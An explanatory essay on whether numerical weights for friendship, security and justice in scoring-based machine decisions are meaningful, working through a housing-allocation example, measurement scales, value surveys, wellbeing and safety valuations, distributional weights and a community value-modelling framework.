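# Numbers for friendship, justice and security in machine decisions, and whether they mean anything

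## What does a number for friendship, justice or security say?

Many computer systems make decisions by scoring every available option and choosing the one with the highest score. A navigation program can score routes this way, and a public housing program can score flats. The method is fairly uncontroversial when everything that matters about an option has a unit, such as minutes or litres of fuel. It becomes contentious when the choice also affects social goods, which are things people value in their life together that have no natural unit, such as friendship, justice and security. No instrument can measure the amount of friendship in a neighbourhood, yet a system that ranks by score can take account of friendship only through a number. Some researchers therefore propose practical numbers, which hold under stated conditions and only for the community that set them. Critics answer that such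 numbers measure nothing, or that there is no rate at which anyone could trade one of these goods for another.

### Why a score needs a number for each good

In an invented case, a housing program has to choose between two flats for a family. Its staff have scored each flat from 0 to 10 on three goods: friendship (how well the family could keep and make friends there), security, and justice (how fair the allocation would be to the other households waiting). Flat P is close to the family's friends but has a poor front door, while Flat Q has a good door but is far from everyone they know. The family lives in Town A, which has decided how heavily each good should count.

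| | Friendship | Security | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat P | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat Q | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Town A's weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The figures for the flats are levels: a level is how much of a good an option contains or produces. If one flat had the higher level on all three goods, the program could stop there. But P is better for friendship, Q is better for security and justice, and the levels alone do not settle which flat is better overall. The usual way out is a weighted sum. The program multiplies each level by a weight and adds up the results:

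score = sum of (weight × level)

For flat P this gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2. For flat Q it gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.3, so flat P ranks higher.

Leaving friendship out of a weighted sum because nobody knows how to quantify it has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Without the friendship terms, flat P scores 2.2 and flat Q scores 3.3, so the omission changes the family's choice from P to Q. *how do you quantify morality*, a 2016 post on the blog mathbabe, makes the same point about AURA, an algorithm for finding victims of child abuse that was then coming into use in Los Angeles. Errors by such a system can lead to a child being taken from parents who would never have harmed it, or left with parents who do. Its designers have to decide how bad each harm is relative to the other before they can claim that the algorithm follows a moral decision. Anyone who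 argues from only one of the harms in effect gives the other a weight of zero.

Teachers of Stanford's algorithms course, CS161, present the difficulty to students as a budgeting exercise. A sum of money can go to road repair, a hospital expansion, an arts endowment or climate mitigation. This looks like the knapsack problem, which involves picking the most valuable set of items that a limited budget will cover, and which standard methods can solve. The slide shows a cost for every project but only question marks for the values, and the algorithm cannot start until somebody replaces them with numbers.

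All this follows from the decision to rank by a single score. A designer could instead, for example, put security first and use friendship only to break ties. This takes fewer numbers, but such a rule has its own drawbacks.

### Level, importance and exchange rate

Suppose a file contains the entry "friendship: 8". The 8 could be a level, meaning that a flat offers a great deal of friendship. It could be an importance rating, copied from a survey in which a tenant said that friendship matters to her 8 out of 10. Or it could be an exchange rate, meaning that one unit of friendship is worth eight units of something else. These are easy to confuse because each can be written as a single digit.

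An importance rating is how much a person says a good matters to them, usually on a survey scale. It need not rise and fall with the level of that good in the person's life. A man with almost no friends may rate friendship 10 out of 10, while his neighbour, who has many, may rate it 4.

An importance rating also differs from an exchange rate, which is how much of one good makes up for losing one unit of another. Suppose the same lonely man rates friendship 10 and security 6, and is offered two flats. The first is one point better for friendship, which on the program's scale happens to mean one more acquaintance in the building. The second is one point better for security, which means a front door that locks. He chooses the second. This doesn't contradict his ratings, because they were about friendship and security in general and his choice was about one acquaintance and one lock. If the staff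 had made the friendship scale coarser, so that one point meant going from knowing nobody to having a close friend next door, he might well have chosen the first flat without changing his mind about anything.

In a weighted sum, the weights fix the exchange rates whether or not anyone intended them to. If a flat in Town A loses one point of friendship, its score drops by 0.5. A point of security adds 0.3 and a point of justice adds 0.2, so making up for the loss takes about 1.7 points of security (0.5 ÷ 0.3) or 2.5 points of justice (0.5 ÷ 0.2). The sum applies these rates everywhere on the scale, to a family with no friends as much as to a family with dozens, a strong assumption that critics of trade-offs attack. If the program used the lonely man's ratings of 10 and 6 as weights, it would apply the same rate of about 1.7 to him, although no one asked him about it and his actual choice contradicted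 it.

A worked example from recent research shows how much hangs on the units. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the values of a person or a machine as a weighted sum of much the same kind. They keep levels and weights apart. The levels come from functions that grade how far an option promotes each value, and the model assumes that everyone concerned roughly agrees on these, while the weights differ from person to person. (Agreement on levels is itself a demanding condition, because communities define their values differently: Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, describe one mutual-aid group for which fairness means asking for no more help than one gives, and another for which it means an even workload among the volunteers.)

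Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The levels are negative because they represent time and fuel used, so a number closer to zero is better. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Efficiency is twice as important to this driver as sustainability, so the weights are 2 and 1. The city route then comes to 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway to 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The motorway has the better total, even though it is worse on the value the driver considers more important, because its large saving in fuel makes up for a small loss of time.

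Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a result like this depends on the units used for the levels. If fuel is recorded in a unit twice as large and the weights stay the same, the fuel figures halve to −1.0 and −0.6. The city route then scores −4.6 and the motorway −4.8, which reverses their order, although the roads, the car and the driver's stated priorities haven't changed. "Twice as important" has no definite consequence for the choice until someone specifies the units, such as "per hour of travel and per litre of fuel", which makes it an exchange rate between time and fuel.

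Time and fuel are measured in units we can look up, but points of friendship are not, so we have to ask what kind of scale the points belong to.

### What kinds of scale there are

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists, mathematicians and psychologists to settle the question, with the loudness of sounds as the main example. Its members still disagreed widely when they delivered their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) thought that they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed to define it broadly, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and then to ask which operations each scale is based on and how far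 its numbers can be changed without losing information.

His simplest scale, the nominal one, uses numbers purely as labels, as on football shirts. The other three matter for scores.

| Scale | What its numbers carry | Everyday example | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and differences | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant |
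| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Weight in kilograms | Multiply by a positive number |

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. It gives only their order, so the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. A geologist could renumber the scale 1, 5, 6, 40 and so on without making it wrong, as long as harder minerals kept higher numbers. Celsius has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention, so converting to Fahrenheit involves adding 32 as well as multiplying by 9/5. Kilograms have a true zero, so only the size of the unit can change, as in the conversion to pounds.

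A temperature of 60 °C is not twice as hot as one of 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses this case to show that arithmetic on numbers doesn't always reflect facts about what they measure. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 °F and 86 °F, and 140 is not twice 86. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 30 °C to 60 °C is twice the step from 30 °C to 45 °C, and in Fahrenheit those steps are 54 and 27 degrees.

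When survey respondents rate how strongly they agree with something on a scale from 1 to 7, there is no prima facie reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to think that going from 5 to 6 and going from 6 to 7 are equal increases in strength of opinion. Strictly speaking, such answers are ordinal, and so are importance ratings for friendship. Stevens held that most of the scales psychologists widely used were ordinal too, and that strictly the ordinary average should not be applied to them, because it presupposes equal steps. But he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and added that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. This is a reasonable position for a psychologist who can run another study when a result looks odd, but the error is harder to correct for a family that has already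 moved into the wrong flat.

### Two senses of "meaningful"

People who dispute scores for social goods often ask whether the numbers are meaningful, and the word covers two different questions.

A statement is formally meaningful if its truth does not change when someone replaces the scale with another equally permissible one. "This table is twice as long as that one" is formally meaningful because its truth is the same in inches and centimetres, which are equally legitimate scales for length. Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses this example to explain Stevens's principle. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not formally meaningful for temperatures in Celsius.

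"Flat P scores higher than flat Q" fails the test, and so is not formally meaningful, if the friendship levels are only ordinal. In that case, the staff are sure that P is better for friendship than Q and sure of nothing more. They could write 6 for P instead of 8, because 6 is still more than Q's 4. Flat P's score would then fall to 5.2, Q's would stay at 5.3, and Q would win. P's original win depended on the size of the gap, which the staff knew nothing about. With Town A's weights and the other levels unchanged, P needs a lead of more than 2.2 points in friendship to win, and a lead of that size is meaningful only if the points are equal steps.

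Suppose instead that all the levels are on interval scales. If the staff switch friendship to a scale from 0 to 100, the flats get 80 and 40, and Town A has to cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 to keep the same exchange rate, which leaves both scores unchanged. If the staff instead shift the zero of the original scale by adding 10 to every friendship level, both scores rise by 5 and P still leads, by 11.2 to 10.3. P ranks first under every change that an interval scale permits, as long as the weights are adjusted to match the units. But the claim that "P is 17 per cent better than Q" depends on where the zero is, and after the shift the same calculation gives 9 per cent. A program that ranks options by a weighted sum therefore needs levels with equal steps and weights that someone adjusts whenever the units change, but it does not need a true zero for friendship.

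Only the order of the final scores matters when choosing a flat. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat two scoring functions as equivalent if they rank the options the same way, so weights of 2 and 1 are equivalent to weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The levels that go into the scores need more structure than a ranking, even though the output is only a ranking.

The other question is whether the number refers to a real quantity. Realists about measurement hold that measuring means estimating a property or relation that exists independently of the people measuring it and their methods. On this view, a friendship score of 8 is meaningful if there is a real amount of friendship for which 8 could be a right or wrong estimate. Conventionalists think that measurement depends partly on human choices, even in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach observed that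 different thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and concluded that there is no fact about which expands most evenly until scientists pick one as the standard. So a scale isn't meaningless just because it is partly conventional.

A statement can pass either test and fail the other. Temperature is a very strong candidate for a real quantity, yet "twice as warm" in Celsius is formally meaningless. Conversely, the housing program could stipulate that its friendship points are equal steps and write a rule that converts the number of friends within walking distance into points. Comparisons of its scores would then pass the formal test, but whether the points correspond to amounts of friendship or only to the rule would still be an open question. Theorists of measurement have long disputed whether goods like friendship are quantities at all, and the formal test does not settle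 that dispute.

### A quality, or something that need makes comparable

Some people reject scoring values at all. Albert Wenger, an investor who writes about philosophy on his blog Continuations, holds that values guide action without being numerical measures. "There isn't a freedom number," he writes, and he would rather accept that trade-offs between values are irreducibly hard than weigh the values and add them into a score. Aristotle made a related distinction in the *Categories*. He wrote that the most distinctive mark of a quantity is that it can be called equal or unequal to another, as lengths, numbers and periods of time can. He classed justice as a quality. One man may be more just than another, he thought, as one thing may be whiter than another, though he reported that some thinkers allowed such degrees only in people's possession of justice and not in justice itself. In modern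 terms, this comes close to saying that justice can be ranked but lacks the equal steps that a weighted sum needs. The parallel is loose, since Aristotle was describing justice as a settled trait of character, whereas the housing program is scoring the fairness of an allocation.

Yet a defender of practical weights could also quote Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how a builder and a shoemaker can trade fairly when a house and a shoe have nothing in common. He says that things so different cannot truly become commensurate, or measurable in a common unit, but that they can become so "sufficiently" with reference to demand. Money represents demand. If a house is worth five minae (a mina was a Greek sum of money) and a bed is worth one, five beds equal a house. He adds that money has this power by law, not by nature, and that people can change it or make it useless.

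Peacock (2016), in *Aristotle on justice in exchange*, translates the key phrase as "commensurate enough in relation to our needs". He argues that Aristotle meant the common unit to rest on an explicit, deliberate agreement rather than an unplanned custom. Scholars disagree about whether need or currency is the real measure in the passage, and Peacock notes that both answers have philosophical difficulties. On his reading, Town A's weights look rather Aristotelian, since the town set them openly, for a practical purpose, and can revise them. But the passage gives no reason to extend the method from beds and houses to friendship and justice. The builder and the shoemaker each trade something they made for something they need, and either can refuse. In Town A the program makes the trade for the family, and may give up their friends as part of it.

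## How do social scientists and governments put numbers on these goods?

Town A's weights were invented, but a real town could draw on existing research. Psychologists have been asking people to rank or rate their values since the 1960s, and economists have found several ways to estimate what companionship, safety or a fairer distribution is worth in money or in some other good. Some of these methods give importance ratings, others give exchange rates, and few measure the level of a good. A town that took its friendship number from one method and its security number from another could end up with a meaningless total.

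### Value surveys

The best-known early survey is by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, who asked respondents to rank 18 life goals by their importance as guiding principles in their own lives. The list includes true friendship and has separate entries for national security and family security. That separation matters for a housing program because only family security has much to do with housing. Social justice is not on the list, and the nearest entry is equality.

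Ranking prevents a respondent from calling every value vital, but it gives only the order of the values, not how far apart they are. Rokeach's most famous use of the survey needed only the order. He argued that the main political ideologies differ in where they rank freedom and equality: socialists rank both high, fascists rank both low, communists rank equality high and freedom low, and defenders of capitalism rank freedom high and equality low.

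Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, replaced the ranking with ratings in a survey he published in 1992. Its 56 items include true friendship, social justice and national security, each with a short definition. Social justice, for example, is defined as correcting injustice and caring for the weak. Respondents read the list and first rate the value that matters most to them 7, for "supreme importance". Next they rate any value they oppose −1 or, if they oppose none, give the least important value a low rating. Then they rate the rest, with 0 for a value that doesn't matter to them. Rating the extremes first gives each person a fixed top and bottom to rate the other values against.

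People use the same rating scale differently. Suppose Ann rates friendship 6 and her ratings average 5, while Ben rates friendship 5 and his average 3. Ann's rating is higher, but it is only one point above her average, while Ben's is two points above his. Schwartz recommended subtracting each person's average before comparing people, because he was interested in priorities among values. After that correction, friendship is a higher priority for Ben than for Ann. We can't conclude from this that Ben cares more about friendship than Ann does, since Ann may care more about everything.

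A Schwartz score therefore supports a claim about importance, such as that most people in a town rank friendship above national security. Like other importance ratings, it doesn't show how many times more important one good is than another, or how much of one people would give up for more of the other. A town could reasonably use such a survey to decide which goods to score, or to find out whether its older and younger residents have different priorities, but it would need another source for its weights.

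### Pricing contact with friends through life satisfaction

Economists could get an exchange rate for friendship by asking people what they would pay to see their friends more often, but few people have ever faced that choice. Life-satisfaction valuation gets round the difficulty. Researchers take a survey in which people report their income, how often they see friends and how satisfied they are with their lives. They estimate how much satisfaction rises with income and how much it rises with contact, and then work out how much extra income goes with the same rise as the extra contact. A simple version of the model is

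satisfaction = a·ln(income) + b·contact

The natural logarithm, ln, makes an extra £1,000 count for more in a poor household than in a rich one. The researchers estimate a and b from the data. If contact goes up by one step, say from monthly to weekly, satisfaction rises by b. For someone whose income is Y, an extra amount X raises satisfaction equally if

a·ln(Y + X) − a·ln(Y) = b

Dividing by a gives ln((Y + X) ÷ Y) = b/a, so (Y + X) ÷ Y = e^(b/a), and therefore

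X = Y(e^(b/a) − 1)

With an invented income of £20,000, a = 0.25 and b = 0.1, b/a is 0.4 and X is about £9,800 a year.

Powdthavee (2008), in *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours*, applied this kind of method to the British Household Panel Survey, in which the same people were interviewed every year. Participants reported how often they met friends and relatives and how often they talked to neighbours, and rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Powdthavee found that an increase in social involvement was worth up to £85,000 a year, several times what most people in the survey earned. He also found that actual changes in income had very little effect on life satisfaction.

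The second finding largely explains the first. Since a is the divisor in the exponent, a small estimated effect of income produces a very high price for everything else. If a in the invented example falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and b, the effect of friendship on satisfaction, stays the same, the value of the extra contact rises from £9,800 to about £128,000. The estimated effect of income may be too low because people misreport what they earn, and because those who earn more often work longer hours, which can offset part of the benefit.

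The figure also depends on whether it measures income gained or income given up. X is the extra income that would make someone as satisfied as the extra contact would. This person could pay at most Y(1 − e^(−b/a)) for the contact without ending up less satisfied than before. With a = 0.05 that comes to about £17,300, and it can never exceed £20,000, the person's whole income. So the same data give a value of £128,000 or £17,300, and either could be described as what friendship is worth.

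People who are content with their lives may see friends more, in which case b includes some satisfaction that the friends did not cause. By following the same people over time, a researcher can remove the effect of stable differences such as a cheerful temperament, but not that of a spell of depression that keeps someone at home and also lowers their satisfaction.

Powdthavee put a price on how often people meet, which is a limited measure of friendship because it leaves out whether they like or trust each other. Retellings of the study tend to omit this limit. In 2019 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, announced an interview with him under the headline "Having a best friend is worth over $150,000 in extra income", although the study compared people who met others more and less often, not people with and without a best friend.

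The British government uses a similar method. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) gives officials guidance on comparing policy options, and a 2021 supplement covers wellbeing. The supplement's unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The recommended value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower end comes from the value the government already placed on a year of life in good health, and the upper end from estimates of how income affects life satisfaction. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, still referred to the 2021 supplement in June 2026 when an MP asked if she planned to update it.

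If a council's befriending scheme raised the satisfaction of 200 lonely residents by 0.3 points for a year, it would produce 60 WELLBYs, worth £780,000. At the same rate, Powdthavee's £85,000 would correspond to a rise of more than six points out of ten, which no one would expect from seeing friends more often. The Treasury's figure seems much safer to use in a budget. But it puts a monetary value on satisfaction and counts friendship only through its effect on satisfaction, so a friendship that gave someone a year of worry and sleepless nights would count as a loss.

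The Treasury also doesn't want officials to let such figures settle a decision. Economists often summarise a project by its benefit-cost ratio, the monetary value of its benefits divided by its costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) rejects fixed thresholds for this ratio and denies that the department allocates funding simply by ranking projects on it. In the new edition, the Treasury tells officials to consider benefits and costs that can't be valued in money alongside those that have been, according to the University of Birmingham's *The Green Book 2026 Update* (2026). A program that picks the highest score doesn't include this step unless its designers add it.

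### Security in dollars

Governments mostly value security by what people are willing to pay for it. Their main measure is the value of a statistical life, which Eckersley describes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* as pricing a risk by what people would pay to avoid similar ones. The US Department of Transportation sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

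The value of a statistical life is an exchange rate between money and small changes in risk. For example, a new road barrier might reduce the yearly risk of death for each of 100,000 drivers by 1 in 100,000. On average it would prevent one death a year, though nobody can know whose. If each driver would pay $142 for the reduction, together they would pay $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Despite the name, this is not the price of anybody's life. A driver who would pay $142 for the barrier might not accept certain death for $14.2 million, or even a one-in-ten chance of death for $1.42 million.

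Researchers seldom get the rate by asking drivers. When the department set its method in 2013, it relied on studies of the extra pay that workers get in more dangerous jobs. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, which it has since raised to account for inflation and for growth in real incomes, which gives Americans more money to spend on safety. If the figure is used as a weight for security, it will be lower for a poorer country even if people there fear death just as much. It also covers only the risk of dying, so it leaves out the good deal of security that a tenant loses when she lies awake because her door doesn't lock, even if her chance of being killed has hardly changed.

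To value fear of crime and similar harms, economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which they ask, for instance, how much people would pay to cut crime in their area by 10 per cent. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia's law school, distrusts the answers. She says in UVA Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7* that people give erratic figures when they have to turn a serious harm into dollars, and that we learn little from comparing what someone on $40,000 a year would pay with what a billionaire would.

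### Security in days of jail

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, compared liberty and security without converting either to money. American courts may jail a person awaiting trial if the public's interest in safety outweighs that person's interest in liberty, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Many courts now consult algorithms that estimate the risk of a further offence, and Eckersley says these systems trade risk to society against the harm of imprisonment. Somebody must decide how high the risk has to be before a person goes to jail, and that depends on how much added security justifies a given loss of liberty.

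Stevenson and Mayson compared the harm of jail with the harm of crime by asking people to imagine both happening to themselves. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between a crime (burglary, robbery or serious assault) and a stated period in jail. If someone preferred a month in jail to a burglary, for example, the researchers next offered a longer period, perhaps a year. After a few such choices, they asked respondents to state how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They avoided asking about harm to other people because respondents might assume that anyone facing jail had done something to deserve it.

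| Crime | Jail time that the median respondent judged equally bad | Crimes that a 30-day detention would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

The last column is Stevenson's own conversion, which leads to the study's main conclusion. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, she and Mayson apply it to a widely used risk tool. About 2.5 per cent of the people the tool classes as high-risk for violence can be expected to commit a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, jailing them does about 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

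These answers are actual exchange rates, and they come closer to what a weighted sum needs than anything in a value survey. Ignorance of jail or crime doesn't seem to have affected them much. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail, another third reported a crime against themselves or a loved one, and the medians in both groups were almost the same as for all respondents. This check is weakened by the fact that a loved one's time in jail isn't one's own. The wording doesn't seem to have lowered the answers either. If the researchers started everyone at a month, as Stevenson's example suggests, a tendency to stay near the first figure would have made the answers for burglary and robbery longer.

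The conversion into 30 burglaries is less reliable than the respondents' answers. They compared one day in jail with one burglary, and the researchers then multiplied, assuming that 30 days in jail are 30 times as bad as one. But the first day may be the most frightening, or the main harm may begin in the second week, when a detainee loses her job. The comparison with serious assault relies less on this assumption because the median answer there was already a month.

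*Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* gives no such rate for murder, rape or domestic violence. Mayson and Stevenson explain that it makes no sense to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, because nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. They think the method could cover these crimes, but only if someone first assumed how much worse they are than the three in the survey.

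Bambauer and Roth (2021), two other legal scholars, independently came up with almost the same survey. They asked how much prison time people would endure to avoid a crime, and used the answers to judge whether actual sentences were grossly out of proportion to the harm. Stevenson and Mayson's results hardly varied between men and women, but Bambauer and Roth found that women were clearly more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to stay out of prison. In *Choosing Freedom*, an essay in Inquest, all four researchers report this difference and concede that it raises a hard question about whose valuation should count. The essay also gives one day as the typical answer for robbery, where the published article gives three. This doesn't affect the argument about detention, but it means that a month in jail must prevent 30 robberies rather than 10. A program that used the rate as a weight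 would be subject to the same uncertainty.

### Justice as a weight on income

Governments have no unit for justice, but they can adjust other benefits according to who receives them. A distributional weight multiplies each pound that a policy gives to a household, or takes from it, by

(median income ÷ household income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. With η = 0, every pound counts the same. British guidance before the 2026 edition used η = 1.3. For a household on half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so £100 counts as roughly £246. For a household on twice the median, the weight is 0.5^1.3, or about 0.41.

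Weights like these can reverse a decision. For example, a scheme that gives £1,000 to a household on twice the median and costs a household on half the median £300 has a net gain of £700 without weights. With η = 1.3, the gain counts as £406 and the loss as £739, so the scheme has a net loss of £333. It breaks even when η is about 0.87, so whether it should go ahead depends on the choice of η.

It is easy to take 1.3 for a measure of how much British society cares about justice. It is very close to the 1.26 that the economists Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated in 2008, and they got their number from surveys of income and satisfaction. An η of this kind describes how much more good a pound does in a poor household. Somebody who didn't care about fairness at all, and only wanted as much total satisfaction as possible, would use the same weight. A government that thinks inequality is unjust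 in itself could choose a higher η, but then it would be stating a moral position and would need to argue for it. (The model for pricing friendship has an η built into it as well. With ln(income), the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to income, which is the same as setting η to 1.)

Analysts who use distributional weights also assume that income is the right thing to measure. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, splits any principle of fair distribution into a measure, which specifies what people should receive, and a rule, which specifies how it should be shared. Designers of machine learning systems often combine the two into one "fairness metric" and then argue only about the rule. Equal predictive accuracy, for example, has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule, and someone might object to either.

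Philosophers have disputed the measure since 1979, when the economist Amartya Sen criticised John Rawls's theory of justice in a lecture. Rawls measured how well off people are by their "primary goods", which are resources such as income, wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities. Sen objected that people need different amounts of the same resources to live equally well. He proposed measuring capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. Suppose two households in Town A have the same income and the program offers each a third-floor flat of the same size in a building without a lift. If one tenant uses a wheelchair, she cannot leave home without help, so the allocation is equal in resources but very unequal in capabilities. A distributional weight would not correct for this, because the two incomes are the same.

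Rawls's defenders can reply that resources are easier to check in public. Officials can verify an income or a floor area, whereas finding out what each tenant can do means asking intrusive questions and deciding which abilities count. Lundgard takes the need for public verification seriously but sides with the capability theorists. He argues that measures in fair machine learning mostly resemble resources and so share their bias against disabled people, and he suggests that communities should choose the relevant capabilities democratically. He adds that a measure of justice need not be a number. In housing, at least, the program could easily close part of the gap by recording whether each tenant can get in and out of each flat. The justice level would then describe how well a flat suits a particular tenant, which can't be determined from the flat's features alone.

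### Exchange rates that nobody chose

Every method so far requires somebody to set or estimate a rate on purpose, but an index can contain rates that its makers never examined. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. In 2010 its designers began to multiply the three scores and take the cube root instead of averaging them, so that a high score on one component would not fully make up for a low score on another. They gave the three components equal weight.

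The economist Martin Ravallion worked out in 2012 what the new formula implied about the value of a longer life. He asked how much extra income per head would raise a country's index by as much as one extra year of life expectancy. In the 2010 index the life score started from zero at 20 years and the income score from zero at $163 a year, which makes the answer

income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

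Zimbabwe had an income per head of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, so the formula values a year of life there at 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about 50 cents. For Qatar, one of the richest countries in the index, the figure was almost $9,000. The earlier method valued a year at about a tenth of income per head in every country, which would have been nearly $18 for Zimbabwe.

The figure is so small because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the index's minimum. Its income score was close to zero, so a few extra dollars raised that score, and therefore the index, by a far larger percentage than an extra year of life could. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country's index could rise even if its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little. He also thought the index valued schooling much too highly, at many times what schooling adds to earnings. He accepted combining the three components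 in a single number, but proposed another formula that would have avoided most of these results while still limiting how far one component could make up for another. He also wanted the index's makers to publish the trade-offs it implied, so that readers could judge whether 50 cents was a sensible price for a year of life.

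## How would a machine use weights set by a community?

Before a program can use a town's own weights, someone has to translate each value into facts a computer can check, then assign a number to how much each fact matters. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a formal model that covers both steps in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, and follow one example from the name of a value to a score.

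### From a word to a score

The model represents a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram with an abstract word such as fairness at the top, narrower ideas below it, and properties at the bottom. Properties are conditions that a program can check against its records. The example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. In uHelp, fairness divides into reciprocity and fair treatment. For reciprocity, the program compares how often a member asks for help with how often she offers it. For fair treatment, it compares the number of tasks each volunteer has taken on with an even split. Another idea, that harder tasks should earn a bigger reward, has no property beneath it yet, so the program can't take it into account, although users can discuss it.

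Each item in the diagram can carry an importance number, which in this example runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (of the utmost importance). The numbers depend on the context. Osman and d'Inverno illustrate this with the two mutual-aid groups mentioned earlier. An association of single parents in Barcelona wants give and take, meaning that members give as much help as they ask for, while a group supporting older people wants an even workload. The group supporting older people sets the importance of give and take to 0 and that of an even workload to 0.9. The single parents then notice the idea of an even workload, like it, and settle on 0.8 for give and take and 0.7 for an even workload.

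To find out how well a community's rules fit its values, the program multiplies the degree to which they satisfy each property by the importance of that property, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties:

alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

Suppose matching requests to offers has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and an even workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

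This is Town A's weighted sum with a division at the end. The degrees of satisfaction are the levels, and the importance numbers are the weights. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, so a score of 0.475 doesn't mean that its rules are 47.5 per cent fair. If its members halved both importance numbers, the score would also halve, even though their priorities and behaviour hadn't changed. The formula can rank two sets of rules for one community, because only the degrees of satisfaction differ, but it can't show that one community lives up to its values better than another.

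The formula also uses importance ratings as exchange rates, which carries the same risk as in the case of the lonely man. Osman and d'Inverno mention Schwartz's survey scale as one way to collect the numbers. People who find numbers difficult can rank the values instead, and software then converts the ranking into numbers.

The formula doesn't use the importance numbers higher up the diagram. They are there for people to discuss, and each has to be some average of the numbers directly below it. This keeps the diagram consistent, but oddly, adding a minor definition of a value can lower the importance of the value itself. If a community has a single definition of fairness, rated 0.9, and then adds a minor one rated 0.3, a simple average lowers the importance of fairness to 0.6.

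The example also contains a mistake. The property for give and take holds when a member's requests divided by her offers is greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with this ratio. Someone who has asked for help ten times and offered it once therefore satisfies the property, while someone who has offered ten times and asked once does not. This is the opposite of what the single parents wanted and of the description in words elsewhere in the same paper. The fraction is almost certainly upside down. The same formula appears in the longer paper and in a version of the shorter one dated February 2026. The slip is small in a teaching example, but a working program that used this formula would give the best fairness scores to communities of free riders, and members could debate their importance numbers for months without finding the fault.

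### Town B, and Town A under threat

The housing program can use the same method. Suppose Town B offers the same two flats, with the same levels, but cares more about security. Suppose also that Town A has agreed on a second set of weights for cases where somebody has reported a threat against the family.

| | Weights (friendship, security, justice) | Flat P | Flat Q | Security needed to make up for one point of friendship |
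|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 points |
| Town B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 0.4 points |
| Town A, reported threat | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.3 points |

Town B's numbers are community-specific weights, which hold only for the group that set them. Town A's second set consists of conditional weights, which hold only in stated circumstances. Both sets lead to flat Q. The towns haven't contradicted each other, since neither claims that its numbers hold everywhere, and Town A hasn't contradicted itself.

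The model by Osman and d'Inverno treats a context as a list of conditions that must all be true for it to apply. Somebody in Town A has to write that list. If a phone call to the housing office counts as a report, a family that just prefers flat Q can get it by calling, but if only a police report counts, a family too frightened to go to the police is left with the flat that has the poor front door. The town could avoid a sudden switch by moving the weights gradually as evidence of a threat grows, and flat Q would then overtake flat P once the weights had moved about 43 per cent of the way.

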